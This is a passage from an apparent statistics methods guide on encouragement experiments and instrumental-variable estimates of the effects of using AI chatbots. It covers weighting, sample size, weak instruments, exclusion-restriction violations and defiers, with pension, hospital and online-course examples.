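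Regressions let the researcher add covariates, which are characteristics recorded before the encouragement, such as age. Both stages must include the same covariates. When everyone has the same chance of encouragement, covariates mainly reduce noise by accounting for some of the ordinary variation in decisions. Adding patients' characteristics and an indicator for each doctor changed the hospital's prescribing estimate only from −26.5 to −26.7 points. Software should run both stages together, because running the second regression by hand gives the wrong standard errors.

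Covariates matter more when some groups have a better chance of encouragement than others. Suppose the pension provider sends its message to half of its younger members but only a tenth of its older members, because older members need a letter. The two groups are the same size and 20% of each are compliers, but use raises the share choosing a low-fee fund by 10 points among younger compliers and by 30 among older ones. The average effect over all compliers is 20 points, but two-stage least squares with an indicator for age gives about 15.

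This is because the regression gives more weight to groups where the chance of encouragement is closer to 50%, since they provide more information. Each group's weight includes the chance of getting the message times the chance of not getting it, which is 0.25 for the younger members and 0.09 for the older. This weighting would be harmless if the effect were the same in both groups. Some researchers also let the first stage differ by group, using the interactions between encouragement and group as instruments. This gives still more weight to groups where the message has a large effect on use.

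Słoczyński and colleagues recommend estimating the encouragement's average effect on the decision and its average effect on use, and only then dividing the first by the second. In the example, the message raises low-fee choices by 2 points among the younger members and 6 among the older, an average of 4. It raises use by 20 points in both groups, so the estimate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 points, which is correct. To do this in a single regression, a researcher subtracts each group indicator's average from the indicator, then adds interactions between the encouragement and the centred indicators.

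The choice of method can make a large difference or none. Słoczyński and colleagues used data from Oregon's health insurance lottery to estimate how much coverage increased visits to the doctor over six months. In the full sample of 23,441 people, all three methods estimated an increase of about one visit. Among 58 people in three-person households, the recommended method estimated an increase of 4.0 visits, the standard regression 2.8 and the version with interactions as instruments 2.3. People in the first wave of the survey made up 35% of the compliers in those households but received 60% of the weight in the standard regression, and their estimated effect was much smaller than the other waves'. All three estimates are very uncertain because the group is so small, so the example is better evidence about the methods than about health insurance.

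If the odds depend on something continuous, such as income, the standard regression also needs the right formula for how the odds vary with it. In an observational study of retirement saving, Słoczyński and colleagues found that the standard estimate fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percentage points when they let age and income enter the regression more flexibly. A researcher who runs the lottery knows the odds and can use them directly, which avoids the problem. The hospital avoided both problems by giving every patient of an exposed doctor the same even chance.

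### How many people a study needs

A low rate of use makes the complier effect much harder to estimate. Imbens and Angrist derived a formula for the variance of the estimate. When half of the participants get the encouragement, and the leftover variation in decisions is similar in both halves, it simplifies to:

standard error ≈ 2σ ÷ (first stage × √N)

Here N is the number of participants and σ is the standard deviation of the decision after removing the effect of use. For prescriptions in the hospital, σ is about 0.34, N is 11,666 and the first stage is 0.171. These values give a standard error of 0.037, the same as the reported figure.

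The estimate divides by the first stage, so halving the first stage doubles the standard error. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting that takes four times as many people. A first stage of 17% requires about 35 times (1 ÷ 0.17²) the sample needed if everyone who got the encouragement used the AI and nobody else did.

Suppose the pension provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of using the AI advice, at the usual 5% significance level, when about half of members choose a low-fee fund anyway. If everyone in the encouraged half used the advice and no one in the other half did, the provider would need roughly 390 people in each half. With a first stage of 17%, the 10-point effect shrinks to a 1.7-point difference between the halves, and the provider needs roughly 13,600 people in each.

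The required sample size depends on the difference in use between the half that gets the message and the half that doesn't, not on the chatbot's overall popularity. If 60% of members use it without a message and 65% with one, the first stage is only 5 points, and the study needs 400 times as many people as it would if everyone who got the message used the chatbot and no one else did. An encouragement experiment is therefore least practical for assistants that almost everyone already uses.

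The division scales the estimate and its standard error by about the same factor, so it doesn't itself make a result less significant. In the hospital that factor was nearly six, which took the prescribing estimate from −4.6 to −26.7 points. Low take-up reduces significance before the division, by making the difference between the halves small compared with the noise.

A stronger encouragement, such as a payment or a reminder, may be cheaper than a larger sample. Doubling the first stage cuts the required sample by three quarters. But a stronger encouragement also brings in people who would have ignored a weaker one, so the complier effect describes a different group.

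### When the first stage is weak

When the first stage is very small, the ordinary confidence interval can be misleading as well as wide. Suppose the provider studies 2,000 members, and its message raises use from 10% to 14% and low-fee choices from 40% to 43%. The Wald ratio is 75 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the first stage runs from about 1 to 7 points. Even if the 3-point effect of encouragement on those choices were exactly right, the effect of use could be anywhere from 43 points to an impossible 300. The ordinary interval is based on the approximation that the estimated ratio varies symmetrically around the true value, which is poor when the denominator may be close to zero.

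Researchers usually judge the strength of the first stage by its F statistic. With one encouragement, this is the square of the ratio of the first stage to its standard error. It is about 8 in this example and about 1,180 in the hospital. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10, but econometricians disagree about whether that is enough. *Supercompliers* (Comey, Eng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 argument by Lee and co-authors that an ordinary significance test needs an F statistic of 104.7. Angrist and Kolesár argued in 2024 that ordinary methods are typically reliable with one instrument for one treatment.

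Anderson–Rubin intervals avoid the dispute because they are valid however weak the first stage is. They test possible values of the effect one at a time, without dividing by the first stage, and include every value the test does not reject. In the hospital, 84.3% of visits with the offer ended in a prescription, compared with 88.8% of those without. If using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by 50 percentage points, adding 50 points back for each of the 17.1% who used it should bring the first figure up to the second. It gives about 93%, which is too high to be explained by chance, so −50 is ruled out. Trying −27 gives 88.9%, almost exactly the comparison group's rate, so −27 stays in the interval.

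If the researcher can't distinguish the first stage from zero, the Anderson–Rubin interval has no limit in at least one direction, because the data are compatible with enormous effects. When the first stage is strong, the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. Comey and colleagues calculated both kinds for two American job-training trials. The Anderson–Rubin intervals were 9–13% wider with an F statistic of about 23, and 17–25% wider with one of about 13. The calculation is easy, so it makes sense to plan to report these intervals before anyone knows how many people will respond to the message.

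### Who the compliers are

Researchers usually can't tell which individuals are compliers, but they can describe compliers as a group by comparing the two halves again. The table adds detail to the example at the start of this section, with 1,000 members in each half.

| | With the message | Without the message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Users under 40 | 150 | 80 | 70 |
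| Users who chose a low-fee fund | 210 | 80 | 130 |
| Non-users who chose a low-fee fund | 210 | 300 | −90 |

The message added 200 users, of whom 70 were under 40, so 35% of compliers are under 40. Always-takers appear in both columns and cancel out. Among all users in the encouraged half, the share is 50%, because that group also includes always-takers, 80% of whom are under 40. This calculation is a Wald ratio with a different numerator, as Comey and colleagues explain. A researcher can run it in ordinary two-stage least squares software by replacing the decision with the characteristic multiplied by use.

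The last two rows do the same for decisions. With the chatbot's advice, 130 of the 200 compliers (65%) choose a low-fee fund. Without it, 90 (45%) do. The difference of 20 points is the complier effect, which is easier to interpret alongside the two percentages.

Such levels would help interpret the hospital's results. On average, 87% of all visits ended in a prescription, but users were not typical patients, so the chatbot did not necessarily cut their chance of a prescription from 87% to 60%. Other things equal, use was about 6 percentage points lower for each additional ten years of age and 2 points higher on first visits. Only 81% of first visits ended in a prescription, so users' rate without the chatbot may well have been below 87%.

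Compliers are sometimes much more representative. In one of the job-training trials, Comey and colleagues found that the women who took up training because of the offer were similar to the women in the study as a whole. Similar ages and incomes make it more plausible that the complier effect applies widely, but people of similar age and income can still differ in how much they trust a chatbot.

### Why the effect may differ for keen users and refusers

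Always-takers and never-takers may respond to the advice differently from compliers, because people choose whether to use an assistant partly according to what they expect to get from it. Tom may consult chatbots about everything because their advice often changes his mind, or he may have read so much about pensions that one more answer makes no difference. Ruth might ignore the advice if someone made her read it, or she might find it unusually helpful because she had never looked into fees.

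The table gives a partial check on whether the chatbot's advice would affect compliers and never-takers equally. Without advice, 45% of compliers choose a low-fee fund, compared with 30% of never-takers (210 of the 700 non-users in the encouraged half). This difference is a reason to doubt that the advice would affect them equally. Equal figures would have been only mildly reassuring, because people who make the same choice without advice may still react to it differently.

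Several critics have argued that this makes complier effects of little use for policy. *Sharp Instruments for Classifying Compliers and Generalizing Causal Effects* (Kennedy, Balakrishnan and G'Sell, 2020) collects their objections. Judea Pearl wrote that a group nobody can identify "cannot serve as a basis for policies". Angus Deaton compared researchers who study compliers to a drunk who looks for his keys only near the lamppost, because the light is there.

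Kennedy and colleagues reply that researchers can sometimes predict quite accurately who the compliers are. Within any group of similar people, the first stage is the share of compliers. Suppose a message increases use by 30 points overall. If the increase is 30 points at every age, age doesn't help identify compliers. If it is 100 points among the oldest 30% of members and zero among the rest, the compliers are the oldest 30%, and a provider knows exactly whom the estimate describes. Real studies fall between these extremes, so it helps to report both the overall size of the first stage and how much it varies between groups.

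The objection matters most to someone, such as a hospital manager, who wants every patient to consult the chatbot and so also needs to know how the advice would affect the other 83%. If it had no effect on them, prescribing would fall by the 4.6 points seen in the experiment. If they responded as the users did, it would fall by 27 points. The experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, and *Directional AI Advice* goes beyond its evidence when it suggests that broad adoption could substantially change the use of healthcare.

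The effect also depends on the doctors. Among doctors who said that medical knowledge from outside sources was "very helpful", the offer cut prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. Among the others, it cut prescribing by 3.5 points and hardly changed testing. The effect would probably be smaller at a hospital with less receptive doctors, even if the same kinds of patients used the chatbot.

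Who the compliers are also depends on the encouragement. A message saying that the chatbot explains fees will attract members who are curious about fees, while a £20 payment will attract members who want the money. Two studies of the same chatbot with different encouragements could therefore correctly find effects of 20 points and 5 points.

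## Checking that the encouragement works only through use of the AI

Two encouragements can correctly give estimates of 20 points and 5 points only if each changed decisions solely by changing who used the chatbot. Messages can also affect decisions directly, as when a reminder of the deadline prompts Ruth to switch funds. Some members may switch because they think the pension provider wants them to, or because they take its message as a hint that their present fund is poor. Others may read that a chatbot now answers pension questions, decide that the subject is too complicated, and put it off.

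Small direct effects matter because the Wald ratio magnifies them. Suppose the provider's message raises chatbot use by 20 percentage points and also directly makes every member 1 point more likely to choose a low-fee fund. The estimated effect of using the chatbot is then 5 points too high, because the ratio divides the 1-point direct effect by 0.2.

### An offer that put students off an exam

An offer of AI help seems to have had a large direct effect in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *The GPT Surprise*, studied Code in Place, a free online programming course with human teachers and students in 146 countries. They offered a chatbot built on GPT-4 to 3,581 of the 5,831 active students, chosen at random. These students got a cheerful email about the chatbot and a new button on their course home page. The other 2,250 got neither and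 could not open the chatbot.

Nine days later, all the students could take an optional exam. Of those with the offer, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others, a difference of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9). Yet only 14.2% of the students with the offer had used the chatbot by then.

Nie and colleagues applied the Wald ratio to exam scores, not to participation, but their figures allow the second calculation too. Nobody could use this chatbot without the offer, so everyone who used it was a complier. If the offer affected participation only through use, then:

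- using the chatbot changed participation by −4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about −30 points
- users, 62.4% of whom took the exam, would have taken it at a rate of about 92% without the chatbot.

Both figures are hard to believe. Students didn't need the exam for their course certificate, and fewer than half of the comparison group took it. The users had attended slightly more of their first two classes than the students who ignored the offer, an average of 1.75 rather than 1.64. The two groups had almost the same scores on a coding admission exercise and almost the same previous experience. It is unlikely that 92% of the users would have taken the exam when only 41% of the students who ignored the offer did. It also seems unlikely that asking a chatbot about Python stopped nearly a third of the users from taking it.

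A modest direct effect explains the figures better. If using the chatbot made no difference to participation, the offer need only have put off about 5 in 100 of the students who never used the chatbot. Most students had seen the offer, since 78% opened the email, although only 15% clicked its link. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. With the smallest fall in the confidence interval, the exclusion restriction would imply an effect of −12 points on users and a participation rate of 74% without the chatbot, which is less strange.

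The pattern reversed among the 180 students from countries that score low on the United Nations' Human Development Index. With the offer, 42.3% took the exam, compared with 27.5% without it, and 14.4% of those with the offer used the chatbot. Under the exclusion restriction, the effect of use is the 14.8-point difference in participation divided by 14.4%, or about 103 points, which is impossible because an effect can't exceed 100 points. The group is small enough that chance could explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence that the offer had a direct effect. The calculation is still quick to do, and an impossible result in a large group would be a clear warning of a direct effect.

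Nie and colleagues suggest several reasons why the offer might have put students off. Nearly half had joined the course hoping for a programming job and may have feared that AI would take it. Some may have distrusted AI, or been discouraged by seeing it easily do what they found hard. Others may have left to learn from the public version of ChatGPT. There is little evidence for any of these reasons. In a survey after the course, only about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside it, but those who had left the course for ChatGPT were probably the least likely to answer. Earlier experiments in the same course had announced other new features in the same way and raised engagement, so even experienced organisers had little reason to expect engagement to fall.

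### Exam scores for those who took the exam

Nie and colleagues also estimated that using the chatbot raised exam scores by 6.86 points out of 100, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.1. The fall in participation makes this estimate fragile, because scores exist only for the 2,668 students who took the exam, fewer than half of the total, and the offer changed who took it.

Among those students, the average score was 87.0 with the offer and 86.1 without. Suppose the chatbot taught nobody anything and the offer only deterred 4.3 students in every 100. If those students would have averaged 77, their absence alone would raise the average from 86.1 to 87.0. A score of 77 would not be unusual, because the standard deviation in the comparison group was 20 points.

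Nie and colleagues predicted the missing scores from students' characteristics and early participation. They fitted their model to students who took the exam, so it works only if students who skipped the exam would have scored the same, on average, as students with the same recorded characteristics who took it. This is doubtful because a student who falls behind in week five is more likely both to skip the exam and to do badly if they take it.

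Without the predicted scores, the estimate was 4.49 points, and its interval just included zero. With them, the effect of the *offer* was 0.67 points. Dividing that by 14.2% gives 4.7 points, so the 6.86 figure also seems to depend on details of the method. That figure was not statistically significant once Nie and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Nie and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the offer of the chatbot affected exam scores only through use. But the offer also cut the share of students who completed their homework in week 6 by 4.6 percentage points. If some of those students never used the chatbot, the offer may also have harmed their exam preparation. Nie and colleagues found little difference in scores between students who were offered the chatbot but didn't use it and the whole comparison group. But the comparison group includes students who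 would have used the chatbot if they could, so the two groups are not alike.

### Messages that change how people receive the advice

A message can also change how much the advice influences people who would have used the AI anyway. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to change their mind.

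Among people who saw no message beforehand, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party and saw a photograph of the head of OpenAI with a politician from the other side. This second group also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

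Everyone in this experiment talked to the chatbot, so the message can't have worked by changing use. In an encouragement study, a similar message would distort the estimate by also changing how the advice affects always-takers like Tom. Suppose the pension provider's message includes a warning about bias that weakens the effect of the chatbot's advice by 28%, so the advice makes people 14.4 percentage points more likely to choose a low-fee fund instead of 20. Suppose also that 20% of members are compliers and 30% are always-takers. The message raises low-fee choices by 14.4 points among compliers, but lowers them by 5.6 points among always-takers, who would otherwise have heard the advice without the warning. The effect of encouragement is 0.2 × 14.4 − 0.3 × 5.6 = 1.2 points. Dividing this by the first stage of 20 points gives an estimate of 6 points, far below the advice's effect with the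 warning (14.4) or without it (20).

It is hard to tell from a message's wording alone whether it will do this. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried an even-handed message, which said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and found no clear effect. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a different warning roughly halved persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The general version of this warning also named no political side, but it said that chatbots can have motives and that people can instruct them to manipulate. The warnings did not measurably reduce trust in AI, so a survey question about trust would not have revealed their effect. In both studies the chatbot was trying to persuade people on political or economic questions, and warnings may matter less when people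 have sought the advice themselves.

Tips on using the AI cause a similar problem. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) gave econometrics students at a Chilean university an assistant built on ChatGPT and the course's own materials. Before the final exam, a random half of the students got emails about how to study with it, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning. The emails raised reported use of the assistant by 11 percentage points and exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations. If the emails had worked only by increasing use, using the assistant would have raised grades by 2 standard deviations, enough to take an average student past almost everyone else in the class. More probably, the emails helped existing users to study better. Gallegos therefore estimates the effect of receiving the guidance, by email or from a classmate, rather than the effect of using the assistant,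 and finds that it raised grades by 0.39 standard deviations.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that assigning people to a kind of AI conversation can change several features of it at once. Researchers can't separate the effects of those features unless they have enough sources of random variation.

### When the comparison group uses other chatbots

In Gallegos's course, 95% of the students who were not sent the guidance emails used some general AI tool for studying, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and the emails didn't change that. Students who took up the course assistant were therefore mostly adding it to another AI or switching from one. In an earlier experiment in the same course, emails that only encouraged students to try the assistant raised reported use from 51% to 62% and had no detectable effect on midterm grades. At most, this suggests that the assistant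 added little to the AI students already had. It doesn't show that AI fails to help students, and with 303 students the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Use of other chatbots changes the meaning of Y(0), the decision a person would make without the study's chatbot. Suppose the pension provider's message brings in 200 extra users per 1,000 members, but 120 of them would otherwise have asked ChatGPT and got the same advice. Only the other 80 get AI advice because of the message. If the advice makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to choose a low-fee fund, the message produces 16 extra low-fee choices.

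Dividing 16 by 200 gives 8 points, the average effect of using the provider's chatbot instead of whatever the compliers would otherwise have done. The provider needs this figure to decide whether the chatbot is worth promoting. Dividing 16 by 80 gives 20 points, the effect of AI advice compared with no AI advice. This calculation requires data on all AI use and is valid only if the chatbots give equivalent advice. If the provider's chatbot is better, some of the 120 who switch to it will also choose differently, which violates the exclusion restriction because they would have used an AI either way. Switching between assistants can also create defiers, as a later section explains.

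The hospital experiment in Sichuan probably came closer to a comparison with no AI. Its patients were mostly rural, 44% were farmers, and the researchers expected few to use other chatbots. Any outside use would probably have made the estimates too small, because other chatbots give advice in the same direction. *Directional AI Advice* reports how six widely used models replied to the patients' opening messages. When these models mentioned diagnostic tests, they recommended them without a warning at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%.

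Server logs record who used the study's own chatbot, but not who opened ChatGPT in another tab. Researchers usually have to ask participants about outside use, and they should ask both the encouraged and unencouraged groups, because a difference between the groups' answers suggests that the encouragement changed outside use. Gallegos stapled a short survey to the exam papers, and the midterm sample covered about 80% of enrolled students. But the course assistant did not track individual use, so students also had to report their own use of it, and those who had received three emails recommending it may have been more willing to say they had tried it.

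Adjusting the results of an encouragement study for outside use is risky because the encouragement may have changed that use. Reporting outside use as a separate outcome for the encouraged and unencouraged halves is safer.

### Wording, placebo messages and delayed access

The simplest remedy is a plain message that says what the chatbot does and how to open it, without deadlines, praise, warnings or tips. If members need a reminder of the deadline, the provider can send it to both groups. If lawyers require a warning, it can go inside the chatbot, where every user will see it, encouraged or not. The hospital's chatbot, for example, reminded patients on screen that it did not replace professional medical advice. However, a plain message may attract fewer users, and a smaller first stage magnifies the bias from any direct effect that remains.

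Another remedy is to send the comparison half a placebo message. It should match the encouragement in sender, timing, length and the decision it mentions, but leave out the AI. The pension provider could tell one half that a chatbot can answer questions about their choice of fund, and the other half that they can review their choice on the website. Any effect of the reminder then appears in both halves and cancels out when they are compared. The hospital sent its comparison patients neither a link nor a message. A note asking them to think about their symptoms before the visit would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of a prompt to prepare.

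A placebo message cancels only the effects it shares with the encouragement. In the coding course, an email about another new feature would have cancelled the effect of getting an extra email, but not the effect of any worry about AI and programming jobs. To measure that second effect, researchers can add a group that gets the encouragement while the AI is unavailable. The course could have told some students they would get the chatbot a week after the exam. If these students had also been less likely to take the exam, their use of the chatbot could not have been the reason. This design has problems too, because students might put off revising until the chatbot arrived or use ChatGPT in the meantime.

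Researchers can sometimes check for direct effects in data they already have, as Ni and colleagues did with the Alibaba agents who never sent the assistant's suggestions. Access appeared to raise these agents' customer ratings by 0.039 points, almost as much as the 0.042 points for all agents with access. With a standard error of 0.030, the estimate is consistent both with no direct effect and with one as large as the whole improvement.

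The same check is much more convincing for speed. Access cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by about 8% overall, with no sign of a reduction among agents who never used the assistant. Anyone who runs such a check should report how large a direct effect it can exclude, as well as whether the result is significant.

### Putting limits on the direct effect

If a direct effect remains possible, a researcher can work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The calculation is simplest when nobody can use the AI without the encouragement, as in the hospital. If the encouragement by itself changes non-users' decisions by an average of *d*, the Wald ratio is wrong by:

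error = *d* × (share of the encouraged who don't use the AI ÷ share who do)

*OpenCollab* (2026), a paper about teams of AI coding agents, derives this formula, in which the effect of use includes any direct effect on users. In the hospital, 17.1% of visits with the offer involved use of the chatbot and 82.9% did not, so the error is 4.85 times *d*. The estimated effect of use on prescriptions was about −27 points. If the offer changed prescribing for non-users by at most 1 point in either direction, the effect of use was between about −32 and −22 points, before allowing for sampling error.

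If the chatbot had no effect, the offer alone must have cut non-users' prescriptions by about 5.5 points. That seems unlikely, since these patients ignored the chatbot and a doctor wrote the prescriptions. The corresponding figure in the coding course is similar, at 5 points, but a direct effect is easier to believe there. An email can more easily sway a decision about an optional exam, and assuming no direct effect means accepting that 92% of the users would otherwise have taken it.

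The limit on *d* is a judgement, so researchers should set it before they see the results. *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis* (2020), which deals with health programmes on mobile phones, recommends choosing it case by case. A placebo or delayed-access group can help justify the choice. The range from the simple formula may be wider than necessary, because the formula does not use all the information in the data. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives the narrowest possible bounds for yes-or-no decisions.

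Direct effects cause larger errors when take-up is low. A 1-point direct effect causes an error below 2 points only if at least a third of the encouraged group uses the AI. If only 5% use it, the error is 19 points, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

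## What defiers do to the estimate

An encouragement can give a misleading estimate if it stops some people from using the AI, even when it affects decisions only by changing who uses it. The earlier derivation of the Wald ratio assumed that there were no people like Daniel, who uses the pension chatbot only when nobody suggests it. If there are some, the ratio can be too high or too low, or even have the wrong sign.

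### The formula with defiers included

Let c again be the share of compliers and f the share of defiers. The complier effect and the defier effect are each group's average effect of using the chatbot, compared with not using it. Always-takers and never-takers still cancel out, so the effect of encouragement is c × complier effect − f × defier effect, and the first stage is c − f. Dividing one by the other gives:

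Wald ratio = (c × complier effect − f × defier effect) ÷ (c − f)

The effect on defiers has a minus sign because the message stops them from consulting the chatbot. Suppose Daniel is a defier and the chatbot would persuade him to choose a low-fee fund. If he gets the message, he doesn't consult it, and the encouraged half makes one fewer low-fee choice. The more the advice would help defiers, the fewer low-fee choices the encouraged half makes.

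Angrist, Imbens and Rubin derived this result when they examined what happens if the assumptions fail. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies that use the allocation of cases to judges and other examiners, describes it as a weighted difference in which the defiers' weight is negative and equals their share divided by the first stage. With 15% compliers and 5% defiers, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. They add up to 1, but the result is not an ordinary average, which would lie between the two effects. Rearranging the formula shows where it lies instead:

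Wald ratio = complier effect + (f ÷ first stage) × (complier effect − defier effect)

As long as compliers outnumber defiers, the ratio is below the complier effect when the defier effect is larger than the complier effect, and above it when the defier effect is smaller. In this example, if the complier effect is 20 points, a defier effect of 40 points gives a ratio of 10, and a defier effect of zero gives a ratio of 30.

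The first stage equals the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, so a first stage of 10 percentage points could mean 10% compliers and no defiers, or 30% compliers and 20% defiers. A given share of defiers also distorts the estimate more when the first stage is small. If 5% of participants are defiers, the estimate gives their average effect a weight of −0.5 when the first stage is 10 points and −2.5 when it is 2 points.

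Real people may be less consistent than Daniel. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) replaces fixed types with probabilities, so someone might have a 60% chance of using the chatbot without the message and 50% with it. Ten such people count as much as one complete defier. When rises and falls in the chance of use partly offset each other, the ratio can lie outside the range of individual effects.

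Defiers also distort estimates of what the compliers are like. In an earlier example, the message added 200 users per 1,000 members, 70 of them under 40, which implied that 35% of compliers were under 40. If 50 of the unencouraged users were defiers, all under 40, there would be 250 compliers, and 120 of them (48%) would be under 40.

### A negative estimate from positive effects

Słoczyński and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 20% of people are compliers with an average effect of 1, and there are no defiers. In the other, 10% are defiers with an average effect of 4, and there are no compliers. The Wald ratio is −2, although the average effect is positive in both groups.

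Suppose the effects are hundreds of pounds saved in pension fees. The compliers are younger members who hadn't thought of using the chatbot, and the defiers are older members who take the message for a sales pitch. Each half of the study has 500 younger and 500 older members.

| | Younger members | Older members | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose use the message changes | 100 compliers | 50 defiers | 150 |
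| Average saving from using the chatbot | £100 | £400 | £200 |
| Change in number of users | +100 | −50 | +50 |
| Change in total savings | +£10,000 | −£20,000 | −£10,000 |

The researcher sees 50 more users and £10,000 less in savings, and calculates that using the chatbot reduces each user's savings by £200. In fact, it raises savings by an average of £200 among compliers and defiers together. The estimate has the wrong sign even though compliers outnumber defiers by two to one, because each defier loses four times as much by not using the chatbot as each complier gains by using it.

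The estimated effect of encouragement is still correct. The message reduced savings by an average of £10 a member, so the provider would be right to stop sending it, but withdrawing the chatbot would be a mistake.

De Chaisemartin (2017) warns that the weighted difference can be a very misleading measure of a treatment's effect, in either direction. Older members who distrust financial marketing may have stayed in expensive funds for decades and have the most to gain from advice, which would make the estimate too low. But if the reading Daniel does when he avoids the chatbot usually leads him to the same fund, the defier effect is close to zero and the estimate is too high.

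### When defiers do no harm

If the defier effect equals the complier effect, the ratio is correct however many defiers there are, provided the first stage isn't zero. Both terms in the numerator then contain the same effect, so c − f cancels. Noack (2021) points out in *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* that only the average effects in the two groups have to match, so individuals within each group can respond quite differently.

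Defiers would make the estimate less precise. With 30% compliers and 20% defiers, the first stage is 10 percentage points instead of 30, so the study needs about nine times as many people for the same precision.

It is hard to argue that the effects on compliers and defiers are equal. Defiers, like always-takers but unlike compliers, would use the chatbot without encouragement. Even if they defied for a trivial reason, such as a broken link in the message, they would still be people who look for AI advice unprompted. The reasons for doubting that always-takers respond like compliers therefore apply to defiers too. A later section covers weaker conditions, proposed by De Chaisemartin and others, that give the ratio a causal meaning.

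### How few defiers could erase the effect

A researcher who can't rule out defiers can calculate how much damage a given share of them could do. Rearranging the formula again gives:

complier effect = (ITT + f × defier effect) ÷ (first stage + f)

Suppose the pension provider's message raises chatbot use from 10% to 20% and low-fee choices by 2 points, so the Wald ratio is 20 points. Now suppose that 2% of members are defiers, which means that 12% are compliers. For a yes-or-no decision, the defier effect must lie between −100 and +100 points:

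- At −100, the complier effect is (2 − 2) ÷ 12 = 0.
- At +100, it is (2 + 2) ÷ 12 = 33 points.

With 2% defiers, an estimate of 20 points is therefore compatible with a complier effect anywhere from 0 to 33 points, before allowing for sampling error. In the worst case, the complier effect is zero when the share of defiers equals the size of the ITT, which is 2 points here. With a larger share, the complier effect could be negative.

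*Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects* (Zhu, 2021) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can know the sign of the complier effect if they can confidently put the share of defiers below the size of the ITT, but not if the share could be as high as the ITT and they assume nothing else about defiers. A larger sample would make the estimate of the ITT more precise but wouldn't remove this problem.

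The boundary can be very low. In 1998, Joshua Angrist and William Evans published a study of whether having a third child makes mothers less likely to work. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, so having two of the same sex acts as a natural encouragement. But a couple who want at least two boys will stop after two boys and try again after a boy and a girl, which makes them defiers. Zhu calculates that if only 0.52% of families were defiers like these, the sign of the effect would be unknowable.

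*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* finds a similar weakness in a study that deliberately encouraged people to vote. In an American experiment, researchers told some people that they would monitor whether they voted and report it to their neighbours. A later analysis used this message to estimate whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in another. The estimate was 12.4 percentage points, from 229,435 observations, but the lower limit on the effect among compliers reaches zero if about 1% of people are defiers. After allowing for sampling error, the sign of the effect is secure only if defiers make up no more than 0.65% of people. Such an intrusive message could easily have put at least that many people off voting.

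Studies of AI advice that use a message as the encouragement will often be vulnerable to a small share of defiers. If the message changes decisions by only 1 or 2 percentage points overall, defiers making up 1% or 2% of the sample could in principle account for the result, even if the Wald ratio is large.

The data can sometimes rule out the possibility that defiers reversed the sign of the estimate. Defiers use the AI only when they aren't encouraged to, so their share can't exceed the rate of use in the unencouraged half or the rate of non-use in the encouraged half. If only 1% of unencouraged members use the chatbot and the ITT is 2 points, there are too few defiers to reverse the sign. Zhu shows that researchers can make this check when few people in the comparison group use the treatment.

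Members' decisions also limit how much defiers can distort the estimate. In the worst case, every defier in the unencouraged half uses the chatbot and picks an expensive fund. Suppose 10% of unencouraged members use the chatbot, and nine in ten of those users pick a low-fee fund. Then at most 1% of members can be defiers of this harmful kind, too few to produce an ITT of 2 points by themselves. The formulas in *A General Approach* include this limit and others like it.

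### How many defiers, and how different

Assuming a defier effect of −100 points is very pessimistic. Noack lets the researcher vary two quantities: the share of defiers and how much they differ from compliers. In the simplest version, the second quantity is the gap between the complier effect and the defier effect, and:

complier effect = Wald ratio ± (f ÷ first stage) × gap

If 2% of people are defiers, the first stage is 10 points, and the average effects for compliers and defiers differ by at most 30 points, the complier effect lies within 6 points of the Wald ratio of 20, between 14 and 26.

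The researcher can also ask how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. To change the sign of the complier effect, the gap would have to exceed the ITT divided by the share of defiers. In the pension example, that is 100 points with 2% defiers, 40 points with 5% and 20 points with 10%. Noack calls the line through these combinations of gap and defier share the breakdown frontier. People who disagree about defiers can use it to see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion. Someone who thinks there might be 5% defiers, but doesn't believe their average response could differ from the compliers' by 40 points, can still accept that the complier effect is positive.

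Noack's full method compares the whole range of outcomes for compliers and defiers. For a yes-or-no decision, it limits how far the two groups can differ in the share who would choose the option with the advice and in the share who would choose it without. It also discards combinations that the data contradict, so its bounds can be narrower than those from the simple formula.

Noack applied this method to the family-size study, where the standard estimate is that a third child makes mothers 13 points less likely to work. The data alone were consistent with up to 37% defiers. With 43% compliers as well, four in five couples would be basing the decision to have a third child on the sex of their first two, which Noack considers implausible. De Chaisemartin had used an American survey to argue that 5% was a cautious upper limit. Even with that limit, the negative sign is secure only if the employment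 rates of compliers and defiers differ by less than 5 points, both with a third child and without one. Noack regards this as a strong assumption. The finding that a third child reduces mothers' earnings was more robust and still held with 5% defiers.

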